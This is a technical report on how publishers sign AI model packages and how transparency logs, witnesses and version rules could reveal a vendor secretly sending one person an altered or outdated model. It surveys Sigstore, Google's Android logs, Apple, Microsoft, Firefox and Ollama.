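OMS lets a publisher sign with Sigstore, a bare key, a self-signed certificate or a company's private certificate system. This makes adoption easier, but it also means a valid OMS signature may not appear in any public log.

The chip maker NVIDIA uses OMS to sign every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalog. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, the model hub owned by Google, signs each model automatically during upload. The hub confirms the uploader's identity, obtains a short-lived certificate, stores the signature next to the model and shows visitors a "signed" status. Authors don't have to do anything, which is probably the only way to get most of their models signed.

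Because the hub both confirms who the author is and runs the signing software, an intruder with enough control over it could sign an altered model in the author's name. The experiment records every signing in Sigstore's public log, so an author who checked the log could discover the forgery afterwards.

Adoption on Hugging Face looks much weaker. Publishers there can sign commits (the individual changes they upload) with long-lived keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the site's models used this feature. The figure comes from earlier research, including *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), so it predates OMS and may be out of date.

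A more recent count, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026), covers software in general. It examined 5.87 billion commits in World of Code, an archive of open-source projects, and found signatures on 17.59% of them. Only 0.02% of the signed commits used the family of certificates that includes Sigstore's. This suggests that developers who already sign their work have mostly kept their long-lived keys. It doesn't measure how many AI models have signatures, since a developer can sign a model without signing any commits.

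The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), another industry group, published a guide that describes maturity levels for model signing and lists further standardization among its future directions.

### Two models, two valid signatures

Suppose every publisher adopted all of this tomorrow. The vendor of assistant model 4.1 builds the normal package, M, and signs it for everyone. It then changes the weights to make a second package, M′, for one woman's phone. An employee logs in with the same address as before, gets a second ten-minute certificate and signs M′. Each phone performs the full set of checks:

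| Check | Everyone else's phone, with M | Her phone, with M′ |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the package | 5d1c88e2... | a07e39f4... |
| Do the files match the manifest? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the signature valid for this hash? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the signer releases@vendor.example? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the bundle prove that the log has an entry? | Yes | Yes |

The only difference is the hash, and her phone has nothing to compare it with. The phone checks the manifest for M′, and the signature correctly shows that the vendor approved M′.

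The log's proof doesn't help her phone either, because it shows only that the log contains an entry for M′. Google overstated the protection when it announced the signing software, claiming that logging signatures ensures that "split-view attacks are not possible" and that every user gets the same model. The log holds two entries from the same signer, and somebody who reads it might ask why, but the verification on her phone doesn't check for other entries. If the vendor signs with a bare key instead, there may be no public entry to find.

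A signature may not prove what the vendor called the model, because it covers only what is in the signed statement, and that might be just a list of files and their hashes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the format can also hold details such as the model's version, but a publisher doesn't have to include them. If the woman later obtained a copy of M, the two signatures would prove that the vendor had approved two different packages, but not that it had called both of them 4.1, unless both statements included the version. The vendor could reply that M′ was a test release or one of the 400 legitimate variants.

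A missing version number also helps attackers who can't sign anything. Suppose version 3.8 had a flaw that made it miss a certain kind of scam. An intruder on the download server could send the woman the old package, with its original bundle, under the name 4.1. The vendor signed those files, so every check in the table would pass. A signed version number would expose the switch if the phone compared it with the version it had requested.

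The same intruder still couldn't create M′ without access to the vendor's account or key, or a failure at one of the services that confirm the vendor's identity. The woman's phone would need reliable information about what the vendor signed for everyone else to detect M′.

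## How does a public log reveal that people were shown different versions?

If a phone accepts only models listed in a transparency log, the vendor must publish the hash of every package it sends, including one meant for a single user. This reveals the targeting only if that user and everyone else see the same log, and if each entry states which version it belongs to. The phone also needs a way to reject old models, because their entries are never removed from the log.

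The precedent is Certificate Transparency, the logs of website certificates. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, the manual for a log of phone software, credits it with greatly reducing the number of wrongly issued certificates. Devices that use newer logs check a proof that an entry is already in the log, whereas browsers usually accept a log's signed promise to add a certificate. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda gives the Go Checksum Database as a working example. Google uses it to record the name, version and hash of packages written in the Go programming language, and the standard download command checks a proof for every package it fetches.

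### A tree of eight releases

Suppose a log holds eight releases of the assistant model, from 3.4 to 4.1, all for one type of phone. Each entry is a line of text with the model's name, version, hardware type and package hash. The log's operator hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then joins neighboring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains. These hashes form a Merkle tree, and the last one is its root hash, R8.

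```
                        R8
              /                    \
          h1234                    h5678
         /     \                  /     \
      h12       h34            h56       h78
     /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4        h5   h6   h7   h8
   3.4  3.5  3.6  3.7       3.8  3.9  4.0  4.1
```

For example, h78 is H(h7 || h8), and R8 is H(h1234 || h5678). Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. The operator signs a checkpoint, a short statement of the log's size and root hash at one moment. Anyone who holds the checkpoint for R8 therefore has a fingerprint of all eight entries.

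### Proving that a release is in the log

A phone that has downloaded version 4.1 doesn't need the other seven entries. The server sends it an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes: h7, h56 and h1234. The phone then does the following:

1. It hashes the entry for its own package to get h8.
2. It computes h78 = H(h7 || h8).
3. It computes h5678 = H(h56 || h78).
4. It computes H(h1234 || h5678) and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

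If the two values match, the entry is in the tree. To fake a proof for a missing entry, an attacker would have to find other inputs that produce the same root, which means finding a collision in the hash function.

With eight entries, the phone could download the whole list, but the proof stays small as the log grows. Each time the log doubles, the tree gains one row and the proof gains one hash. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2^20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, while the hashes of all the entries would take about 34 megabytes. At a billion entries, the proof is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

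### Proving that the log has only grown

The phone also has to check that the operator hasn't rewritten old entries. Suppose it last updated its model when the log had six entries and 3.9 was the newest version. It stored the checkpoint from that time, whose root was R6 = H(h1234 || h56). The server now sends the checkpoint for R8 with a consistency proof, again made up of three hashes: h1234, h56 and h78.

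The phone first computes H(h1234 || h56) and checks that the result is R6, the root it stored. It then computes H(h1234 || H(h56 || h78)) and checks that the result is R8. Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, so the first six entries must be the same in both trees. If the operator had replaced the entry for version 3.5, h1234 would be different in the new tree, and no single value would satisfy both checks.

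### When the phone must refuse a model

To use the log, the phone stores the operator's public key, the vendor's key or signing identity, and the last checkpoint it accepted. It receives the package with its signed manifest, an inclusion proof, a checkpoint and, if the checkpoint is new, a consistency proof. It then makes five checks:

1. The package matches the manifest, and the vendor's signature is valid.
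2. The log entry contains the name and version that the phone requested, its own hardware type, and the hash it has just computed.
3. The inclusion proof leads from this entry to the root in the checkpoint.
4. The operator's signature on the checkpoint is valid.
5. The new checkpoint extends the stored one.

The package includes the proofs, so the phone can make all these checks without contacting the log. If the checks pass, the phone replaces its stored checkpoint with the new one. Transparency.dev, a website for people who build such logs, calls the stored checkpoint the "golden checkpoint".

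The second check is easy to get wrong. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) describes a flaw in Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing and verifying files. An attacker could craft a bundle that passed verification even though its log entry did not refer to the file's hash. A valid proof about another file does not show that the model a phone is about to run was logged.

The phone must refuse the package if any check fails or any required proof is missing. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the log by leaving out the proof. Failures can also have innocent causes, such as a damaged download or an outage at the log, so the phone needs a fallback. It can usually keep running the model it already has.

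### A second log for one person

All five checks can pass on a phone that receives a different log from everyone else. Suppose the vendor runs the log and wants to give one woman M′, the altered package from the earlier example, in place of the normal package M. It builds two trees with the same first seven entries, but entry 8 contains the hash of M in the public tree and the hash of M′ in the tree it shows her.

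Her phone receives h7, h56 and h1234 as its inclusion proof, the same three hashes that other phones receive, because none of them depends on entry 8. Her phone computes a different root, R8′, but it matches the checkpoint that the vendor signed for her. The consistency proof also verifies, because both trees extend the one with six entries. An operator that shows different versions of a log to different people in this way creates a split view.

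The vendor then has to keep up the deception. Her phone has stored R8′, so it will accept only checkpoints that extend her tree. When version 4.2 comes out, the vendor must add it to both trees and recognize her phone every time it requests an update. If her phone ever receives the ordinary checkpoint, the consistency check will fail.

A phone that skips the consistency check loses this protection, and the vendor could discard the second tree after a single delivery. Google tells Pixel owners that the check is optional because third parties perform it continually. But they can only check the tree they see, which may not be the one shown to a targeted phone.

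### Countersignatures from witnesses

The usual remedy is to use witnesses, independent parties that each countersign a checkpoint after checking that it extends the last one they saw from that log. Running a witness takes few resources because it stores only one checkpoint per log and the log's operator supplies the consistency proof. In Valsorda's example of a server for looking up people's encryption keys, collecting the countersignatures added less than a second to each update.

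Suppose a phone accepts a checkpoint only if at least two of three witnesses, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have countersigned it. All three have already signed the checkpoint with six entries. The vendor sends R8 to Alder and Birch, and both sign it, so phones everywhere accept the public tree. It then sends R8′ to Cedar, who hasn't seen R8 and signs too. R8′ needs one more signature, but Alder and Birch have already signed a different root for a log of the same size, so they refuse. The woman's phone finds only one countersignature and rejects M′.

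Under this policy, one dishonest witness is enough for the attack to succeed. If Birch is dishonest, Alder and Birch sign the public checkpoint, and Birch and Cedar sign hers. Alder and Cedar have followed the rules, and neither has seen anything wrong.

The protection depends on how many of the n witnesses must sign a checkpoint before the phone accepts it (p) and before the monitors accept it (m). Monitors read the log's entries and look for ones that should not be there. If p + m is greater than n, showing the phone and the monitors different trees requires at least p + m − n witnesses to sign both checkpoints, which an honest witness would not do. If p + m is n or less, the operator can show each tree to a separate set of honest witnesses.

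| Witnesses | Signatures the phone requires | Signatures monitors require | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Valsorda writes that witnesses protect clients unless a quorum, the number of witnesses the phone requires, colludes with the log. By this count, that holds only if monitors see signatures from every witness. Valsorda does warn that if phones require signatures from three of ten witnesses, monitors must receive signatures from at least eight. The commenter agwa made the same point on Hacker News and added that monitors did not yet have a standard way to get the extra signatures.

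Requiring more signatures makes a split view harder to create but also makes updates less reliable. If phones need seven signatures out of ten, an outage at four witnesses stops all new releases. Witness operators can reduce this risk by each running several machines, with phones accepting a signature from any of an operator's machines.

Witnesses also don't check what the entries contain, so they would countersign a log that listed a malicious model, provided the log had only grown since the last checkpoint.

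### Who runs witnesses in 2026

Several organizations run witnesses, but many of the witnesses are still for testing. The Witness Network, a public directory, lists witnesses and the logs whose operators want countersignatures, and the witnesses automatically add new logs from its lists.

Google's TrustFabric team runs a development witness and a staging witness, which is used to rehearse changes before they go live. As of April 2026 the team was still preparing a production witness, according to Transparency.dev. The network company IPng runs a testing witness and a staging witness, and has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs. Its production witness has no launch date, according to IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*. Geomys, Valsorda's company for maintaining open-source software, also runs a staging witness, and warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that it has "decent odds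 of encountering bugs".

Valsorda's key server shows why the choice of witnesses matters. It requires signatures from any two of TrustFabric, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys, but Geomys also operates the log. If monitors also accept any two signatures, Geomys could create a split view without colluding with either of the others. This matters little for a demonstration that uses test witnesses, but if a phone vendor copied the arrangement, its users would have almost no protection against the vendor.

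The first production policy of Sigsum, an open-source project for logging signatures, uses three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). Rudberg acknowledges that the three companies share a parent. Whoever controls the parent might be able to influence all three, so counting them as independent witnesses overstates the protection.

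Witnesses can also run on dedicated hardware. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that 15 people or organizations around the world look after ArmoredWitnesses, small devices that only witness logs. The hardware designs and software are public. This makes it harder to coerce the people who hold the devices, but Google's TrustFabric team operates the network and stakes its reputation on all of them. Someone who distrusts Google should probably treat the 15 devices as a single witness.

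On this evidence, a phone vendor in 2026 could find enough witnesses to test a policy, but would struggle to assemble a production policy whose witnesses have several unrelated owners. It could recruit its own witnesses, but outsiders would then have to judge whether those witnesses were independent.

### Comparing checkpoints and hiring auditors

Users can also compare checkpoints directly. In a fictional case study on Transparency.dev, a download service considers asking its users to share the manifest of each file they receive. Sharing checkpoints is more useful because each one covers every entry in the log. If two users post checkpoints with the same log size but different roots, the operator's signatures on them prove that it created a split view.

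If the sizes differ, the users need a consistency proof from the operator. A dishonest operator can't produce one, but it could blame the failure on a technical fault. The users also need a communication channel that the operator doesn't control. Most importantly, the targeted person has to take part, because the other 999,999 users all see the public tree and would find nothing wrong if they compared checkpoints only with one another.

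The team in the case study launches its log without solving this problem. It reasons that an attacker would have to maintain a split view indefinitely, and that users can already compare checkpoints on a forum. An automatic exchange would work better for phones, since hardly anyone will post checkpoints by hand.

An independent auditor can do more than a witness. *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* (Meunier and Galicer) describes how the internet company Cloudflare audits WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys. WhatsApp publishes numbered versions of the directory and sends Cloudflare the root hashes of each new version and the one before it. Cloudflare checks that it hasn't already seen a different version with the same number and that the new version follows the previous one, then signs the new version with the time. It later downloads the changes and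 checks that they correctly turn the previous version into the new one.

An auditor's signature protects against a split view only if the auditor is honest and somebody checks for the signature. Meunier and Galicer offer a website and a command-line tool for checking, but few WhatsApp users are likely to try them. A phone that refused models without an auditor's signature would give stronger protection, but that protection would depend on one company, the auditor, being honest, online and free from legal pressure to cooperate with the vendor.

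### Does logging make split views impossible?

Google's 2025 statement that logging model signatures makes split-view attacks impossible holds only if the log's operator is honest or would be caught cheating. Sigstore runs the log, Rekor, so a vendor would need Sigstore's help or Rekor's signing key to create a split view. This is safer than a log that the vendor runs itself, but whoever controls Rekor could still show one phone a version of the log that nobody else sees.

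Witnesses would make this much harder. In *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore announced a new version of its log and promised to build witnessing into it soon. A later Sigstore post said the older version would remain the default for the foreseeable future. Neither post reports that devices check for witness signatures. According to Transparency.dev, an early network of witnesses followed Sigstore's log, but this doesn't protect a phone that accepts checkpoints without witness signatures.

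Google's conclusion that every user gets the same model doesn't follow even if the log is perfectly honest. The vendor can add M and M′ to the same log:

| Entry | Model | Version | Hardware type | Package hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | assistant | 4.1 | chip C | 5d1c88e2... |
| 9 | assistant | 4.1 | chip C | a07e39f4... |

Both entries have valid inclusion proofs that lead to the same root. The witnesses countersign the checkpoint because the log has only grown, and everyone sees the same nine entries. But the woman's phone runs a different model from everyone else's.

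Meiklejohn and colleagues expect publishers to search the log for unintended entries. This can expose a thief who signs models in the publisher's name, but it doesn't help when the publisher itself sends people two different versions, because it intended the entries for both.

Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often do only some of the necessary checks and assume they have verified the whole log. It separates checks on the operator's behavior from checks on whether the entries are safe to rely on. In its statement, Google treats a check on the operator as if it also verified the contents of the entries.

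### One hash per version

The missing rule is that each combination of model name, version and hardware type may have only one hash. Anyone who reads the log can see that entries 8 and 9 break this rule.

A Transparency.dev case study describes a program that checks the same rule for ordinary software. It copies the log and looks for two entries with the same file name, platform and version but different hashes. One team member writes it in a couple of hours, and it can run on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The log contains only the manifests, so the service doesn't have to publish the software itself. A model vendor could likewise log its hashes and keep the weights private.

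The rule works only if each entry includes the model, version and hardware type, and Rekor doesn't require this. Rekor's newer version can log a hash of a signed statement without the statement, according to Sigstore, so a model's version number inside that statement wouldn't be visible in the log.

The names need a fixed format too. Valsorda's key server removes spaces around email addresses and lowercases them before logging them, because users are unlikely to search for every spelling. Without a similar step, a vendor could log M′ under "Assistant" instead of "assistant", and a simple program would treat the two as different models.

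Legitimate variants complicate the rule, because the log needs a separate label for each of the 400 packages of version 4.1. The phone also has to work out its own chip and language instead of accepting the label the server sends. Otherwise, the vendor could log M′ as the package for a chip that no other phone has.

Test groups are harder to check, because the vendor decides which phones belong to them. A phone can verify which chip it has but can't verify that thousands of others are in the same test. Requiring a separate version number for each test model would at least stop the vendor from calling it 4.1. The vendor could still create a test version for one person without breaking that rule, and an outsider would see only an unfamiliar entry in the log.

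With an ordinary log, the phone can't enforce the rule by itself because it receives only a proof for one entry. Valsorda describes work on verifiable indexes, which would let an operator prove that its answers to searches of the log are correct. A phone could then request every entry for version 4.1 and its chip, and refuse the model if there were two. He expected the design to be ready for production before the end of 2026. Until then, somebody has to read the whole log to find the second hash.

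### Old models with valid proofs

Someone who controls the download server could send one person an old model instead of creating a new one. Version 3.8, which has a flaw that makes it miss some scams, is still entry 5 in the log. Its inclusion proof in the tree of eight releases is h6, h78 and h1234, and it verifies against the newest checkpoint. Sending 3.8 to one person would therefore not break the one-hash rule or create a split view.

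A phone that requests version 4.1 by number will detect that the server has sent an older version instead. But a phone looking for an update often doesn't know the newest version number, so it asks the server what is available. The server can answer "3.8" even when 4.1 is out, and as Valsorda points out, an inclusion proof doesn't show that an entry is the latest one.

The sender could also use an old checkpoint from when the log had five entries and 3.8 was the newest version. The operator and the witnesses signed it honestly, and their signatures are still valid. A phone that has stored a later checkpoint will reject it, but a new or recently reset phone may have nothing to compare it with.

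A dishonest log can also hide recent entries from monitors by showing them an old checkpoint. In the discussion started by noident, agwa pointed out that the monitoring tool for Valsorda's key server was vulnerable to this because it didn't check how old a checkpoint was. Valsorda's updated article recommends checking the time that witnesses attach to their signatures, which takes about 15 lines of code. His server also publishes a fresh checkpoint once a day when there are no new entries, so an honest log doesn't look out of date.

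A phone can use the same method and reject any checkpoint whose witness signatures are more than, say, two days old. This check shows that the phone has a recent view of the log, but not that it has the newest model.

A minimum version addresses that more directly. The phone can remember the highest version it has installed and refuse anything lower. Android keeps the previous model for a few days so that it can go back if the new one is faulty, and a minimum version makes this harder. The vendor can solve this by releasing the old model again under a higher version number. New phones have no history, so the vendor can sign a statement that sets the minimum and publish it in the log. The phone then needs some assurance that the statement is current.

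An expiry date sets a limit on how long an old approval remains useful. The vendor could sign a statement that approves version 3.8 for 30 days and renew it only while that version is safe to install. Suppose the last approval for 3.8 has expired. The three protections would then have these effects:

| What the sender does | Phone remembers its highest version | Phone requires a recent checkpoint | Phone checks the expiry date |
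|---|---|---|---|
| Sends 3.8 with today's checkpoint to a phone that has 4.1 | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Sends 3.8 with today's checkpoint to a new phone | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Sends 3.8 with an old checkpoint to a new phone | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |

The expiry date catches all three cases, but it needs a correct clock. An attacker who can set the phone's clock back can make an old approval look current. Expiry dates also cause problems for phones that stay offline longer than the approval lasts. Shorter approval periods give a sender less time to exploit an old model but require more frequent renewals. With a 30-day period, a sender could still give someone version 3.8 for up to 30 days after the vendor last approved it.

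## Which devices can check their models against a public log?

Android phones come closest to being able to check their models against a public log, but mostly for models that arrive inside a larger file. Google keeps public logs for Pixel system images, updatable parts of Android and its own apps, and each file's log entry also covers any model packed inside it. The phone's owner has to run the check from a computer, because the phone doesn't do it itself. It's unclear from Google's documentation whether any public log covers models that phones download separately. Apple and Microsoft don't appear to offer an equivalent for the models on their devices.

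### What Google's logs contain

The Pixel log came first. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, the company adds an entry whenever it releases a factory image (the complete system software) for a Pixel 6 or newer phone. Each entry contains a build fingerprint, which is a readable name for that exact build, and the VBMeta digest, which is a hash of the data that Android's startup check uses. That data includes hashes of the sections of storage that hold the operating system, so changing one model file there would change the digest.

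Mainline modules are parts of Android that Google can update through its app store without replacing the whole system. In *Android Mainline Modules Transparency*, Google commits to logging every module it offers as an update. It leaves out pre-installed modules because the Pixel log already covers them, but that log covers only Pixels. On another manufacturer's phone, a module still at its factory version may not be in either log.

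The newest log covers Google's own apps. In *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, Google promised an entry for every production Android app it released after May 1, 2026, including Google Play services, the background software that many other apps depend on. If a Google-signed app released after that date is missing from the log, Google says, "we did not intend to release it."

| Log | What it covers | What each entry contains |
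|---|---|---|
| Pixel images | Factory images for Pixel 6 and newer phones | Build fingerprint and VBMeta digest |
| Mainline modules | Android modules that Google offers as updates | Hash of the whole file, type of hash, package name and version number |
| Google apps | Production apps released after May 1, 2026 | Hash of the whole file, type of hash, package name and version number |

Anyone can read these logs. Google archived the first version of the app log when it moved to a new format in the third quarter of 2026, and says that version holds 1,797,152 entries. The text of those entries is slightly over 200 mebibytes, the web host's limit for a single file, so Google published it as two files. A monitor could keep the whole list on a laptop. To follow an app's full history, it would have to read both the old log and the new one, because a consistency proof can't connect two separate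 logs.

Entry 39 in an earlier log, for Google's system services, is an erroneous test entry. Google argues that because it can't delete this entry, nobody can hide a malicious one either. Anyone who had kept an older checkpoint would notice a deletion, but keeping a malicious entry in the log exposes it only if somebody can tell it apart from the normal ones.

### Checking a phone from a computer

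To check a Pixel's system image, the owner connects the phone to a computer and uses the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool, to read its fingerprint and digest. A program that Google publishes then checks the inclusion proof and prints "OK" or "FAILURE".

This quick check relies on the phone's own software to report the digest, and an attacker who had altered that software could make it report a false one. Google has a longer procedure for people who want more confidence, in which its tools unpack a factory image on the computer and calculate the digest there.

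Checking an app takes more work:

1. The owner turns on USB debugging, finds the app's files on the phone and copies them to the computer.
2. She computes the SHA-256 hash of each file and reads the package name and version number from inside it.
3. She writes these details in the format of a log entry and gives them to the verification program.

For one file of Google Play services, the entry in Google's instructions looks like this:

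```
66aa2d7b9752cdd61065b55c8e16739d8367fa18a0f1c8c84122369f86958f1a
SHA256(APK)
com.google.android.gms
260834035
```

The same method works for Mainline modules. A second tool, Uraniborg, automatically collects every installed package, runs the checks and marks each package "true" or "false". This makes the check practical for a researcher or a company's security team, but few phone owners will install the Go programming language and connect a cable to find out whether their apps are genuine.

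A "false" result can also have a harmless cause. The log covers only Google's apps. It doesn't include those last updated before May 1, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*.

Android's developers have also designed a check that the phone would run by itself. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Firmware Transparency Log 1.0* describes tools that work with Android's startup check. According to a copy of the project's description hosted by Unplugged, the manufacturer would store inclusion proofs on the phone, which could then verify its system software during an update and at every start, without an internet connection. This design is close to the full procedure in which a phone refuses anything without a proof, but it isn't clear that any phone on sale has used it. Google's current Pixel instructions have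 a person run the check on a computer.

The difference matters for Google's claim that any attempt to deploy a "one-off" version of its software "will be detectable", because somebody has to examine the phone that received it. Nothing in the instructions suggests that the phone would refuse a properly signed app that is missing from the log, so the targeted person could use the one-off version for months before anyone looked.

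### Many hashes for one version

In Google's app log, it is normal for one version of an app to have two hashes. If Google, under a secret legal order, logged a special build of an app and then sent it to one person, a second hash would not be enough to identify it.

Android apps often consist of several files, which the app store selects to suit the phone's language, screen and other features. In Google's example, Google Play services consists of 11 files, one main file and ten others, which share a package name and version number but have different hashes. A phone with another language or screen would have some different files, so a single version of the app can have dozens of legitimate log entries.

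The entries have no field for a file's purpose. A monitor can see that a hash belongs to version 260834035 of Google Play services, but can't tell whether the file is the English language file, part of the maps software or a main file altered for one phone, because the log holds the file's hash but not the file itself. A field with each file's name and intended hardware would let outsiders apply the one-hash rule, if phones also checked that field.

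Google's logs also need better protection against split views. *Binaries Under Doormats*, a post by davek, one of the people behind the expansion, describes the log as "independently witnessed". But Google's technical page for the app log describes integration with a public witness network as a plan, and encourages outsiders to monitor the log in the meantime. Until the integration happens, anyone who runs the check has to trust that Google's website gave them the same checkpoint as everyone else.

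### Models inside and outside a logged file

A hash of a whole app covers every model in it. Google's Android System Intelligence app contains the models for Android's screen attention feature, which keeps the display on while the owner is looking at it. These models change only when the app changes, according to *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022). If Google has logged the installed release, an owner who checks the app against the log also checks the screen attention models.

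The caption and reply features can also receive new models from a server, so two phones whose copies of the app match the same log entry could still run different caption models.

It seems to be common for apps to download models separately. A comment in the source code of Android's download library, published by the Android Open Source Project, gives two models, one of them for language detection, as examples of file groups that an app can download this way. The app's hash doesn't cover models delivered separately.

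Suppose the woman who received M′, the altered package of assistant model 4.1, runs Uraniborg on her phone. The assistant app is genuine, so its result is "true". M′ is in the app's private storage, which the tool doesn't check. On an ordinary phone she can't copy the file out to compute its hash, because Android blocks other apps and the owner's debugging tools from reading an app's private files. Her report would be clean for every Google app on the phone but would contain no information about the model.

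Google's log also excludes models in other companies' apps, because it records only what Google itself releases. This applies even when a developer uses Google's machine-learning toolkit and distributes the app through Google's app store.

### Protected Download

Google has built Protected Download, which could close this gap. It is part of Private Compute Services, the open-source component that handles AICore's model downloads. The component's source repository, Google's *Private Compute Services* (2021), describes Protected Download as a way to download resources with support for verification based on a binary transparency log. The stated aim is to ensure that the resources are official ones from Google.

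It isn't clear whether AI models such as Gemini Nano use Protected Download. The main description of the repository, in a copy from April 2025, lists Protected Download and ordinary HTTP download as separate services, and gives "updated ML models" as an example of what the HTTP service delivers. Models could also be among the "resources" that Protected Download handles, but the description doesn't list those resources.

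That description also doesn't specify whether a phone refuses a file that fails verification or only records the failure, and it gives no address where outsiders could read the log. The three public logs cover system images, modules and apps, not these files.

If models use Protected Download, the phone itself would check them, which would be a major improvement on a procedure that requires a cable. But the log would expose targeted delivery only if outsiders could read it.

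Private Compute Services has other, partial protections. Marchiori and colleagues wrote in 2022 that its ordinary download service was limited to "pre-specified global ML models". "Global" implies that Google doesn't make models for individual users. The component's public code also lets outsiders see how a phone requests files. The paper doesn't explain how a phone would know that the server had sent everyone the same bytes.

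Another service, private information retrieval, lets a phone fetch an item from a database without revealing which item it wants. But it doesn't hide which phone is asking, so a server that recognized one phone could answer all its requests from an altered database.

### Apple, Microsoft and browsers

Apple runs a public log for the software behind its cloud AI service, but there doesn't appear to be one for the models on its devices. Some of those models come with the operating system. Agyemang and colleagues describe two systems that deliver the rest. One supplies alternative versions for A/B tests, and the other downloads models on demand.

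Apple distributes its operating system images publicly, so outsiders can compare the models in them even without a log. Agyemang and colleagues extracted models from several of these images and computed their hashes. All 22 iPad models stored in one single-file format were identical to their iPhone counterparts. A researcher could publish a list of these hashes for every release, and others could check it by repeating the extraction.

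The comparison also found three Apple TV models that differed from the versions on other devices only in an internal build label. Their weights were identical, but hashes of the whole packages would not match, and somebody would have to look inside to find out that the difference was harmless.

Models that Apple delivers separately are much harder to inspect from outside. The researchers found them on a virtual test phone after removing its restrictions, which an ordinary owner can't do. One test phone also can't show what Apple's servers send to other phones. The study assumes that Apple's firmware and signed downloads are authentic, so it provides no evidence about targeted delivery.

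davek claims that no other consumer operating system has matched Android's level of binary transparency. This comes from someone who helped to build the Android system, but there is no obvious counterexample. davek also points out that Signal, a private messaging app, lets people confirm that its published source code produces the app they installed. They can do this only on Android, because, according to davek, Apple makes it impossible for apps on its devices.

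Microsoft delivers Phi Silica, a small language model for certain Windows 11 computers, through Windows updates. Its support pages list new versions of Windows AI components by date and processor type. Users can check whether a computer has the expected version number, but there appears to be no public log of hashes for Phi Silica.

Google doesn't appear to publish a log of hashes for Gemini Nano in Chrome. The Android app log could cover Chrome itself on a phone, but the model is a separate download. On a laptop, unlike on a phone, Chrome stores the model in an ordinary folder, so users can hash the files and compare the results with those of other people who have the same version.

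Firefox comes closer to having a public log. Mozilla lists the browser's translation models in Remote Settings, a service it uses to send data to browsers. Anyone can read the list, which includes a SHA-256 hash for each model. Mozilla signs the list, and the browser checks both the signature and the downloaded file. But Mozilla can replace the list, and there is no Merkle tree that would force it to preserve the old entries. It could also, in principle, sign a different list for one user. A volunteer who regularly saved the public list would have a record of past models but no proof that everyone had received the same list.

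### Fetching open models by hash

People who run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can make stronger checks than most phone owners can, because they control the files and can often find other people with the same ones. Whether their tools protect them automatically depends on where the tools get the expected hash.

Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, downloads a manifest with a SHA-256 hash for each part of the model, then checks each part against its hash. This catches damaged downloads but not a dishonest server, because the manifest comes from the same server as the model.

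Two users can check whether they received different models by comparing the hashes of their manifests. Ollama's list of installed models shows the first 12 characters of that hash, which is enough to detect an accidental difference but not to stop a determined attacker. Twelve hexadecimal characters are 48 bits, so someone who prepares both versions could expect to find a pair with the same 12 characters after about 2^24, or 17 million, attempts. A laptop can do this quickly because the manifests are small, so the users should compare all 64 characters.

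On Hugging Face, a developer can request a specific commit of a model instead of its latest version, so that a later upload doesn't change the model unexpectedly. Requesting a specific commit protects against a dishonest server only if the downloading tool also recomputes the hashes. Otherwise, the server can return any bytes for that commit identifier.

A developer can avoid this weakness by putting the model's full SHA-256 hash in the app's code and having the app refuse any other model. If the app is in a public log, the log then covers the model indirectly, because the app's hash covers the expected model hash, which identifies the model. Google could use this method to extend its app log to downloaded models without another log. However, each new model would need an app update, which separate downloads are meant to avoid.

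### Apple's 2021 plan for a shared root hash

Apple once planned to let users confirm that their devices all held the same copy of a sensitive file. In August 2021 it announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Each device would hold an encrypted database of image fingerprints. A neural network called NeuralHash would compute a fingerprint for each photo, and Apple staff could review an account once it had about 30 matches.

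Apple designed NeuralHash to give resized or compressed copies of a picture the same fingerprint, which SHA-256 does not do. To show that everyone had the same database of fingerprints, Apple planned to use an ordinary cryptographic hash. According to its *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021), Apple would include the same database in the operating system on every device and publish the database's root hash on a support page. Users could then compare it with the root hash of their own copy. An independent auditor could confirm that every fingerprint in the database came from at least two child-safety organizations under different governments.

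This is the closest precedent for publishing a hash of an AI model so that users can detect targeted delivery. It was an easier case, because Apple intended to have a single database for everyone, whereas model 4.1 has 400 variants. But the plan was weaker than a transparency log, because Apple could edit the support page and, in principle, show one visitor a different value. The root hash on the device would also come from Apple's software, although Apple said that researchers could inspect the code that calculated it.

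Critics worried mainly about what the database might contain. More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop the plan, partly because governments could press it to search for other kinds of images. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and other security researchers, argued more broadly that scanning on people's own devices creates serious risks, including expansion to other content. A matching root hash would not have answered this objection, because if Apple had added political images to everyone's database, every user would have seen the same hash. The proposed audit was meant to address that risk, but it depended on the auditor and on the organizations that supplied the fingerprints.

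Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing Apple software and produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that it had planned other safeguards against false matches.

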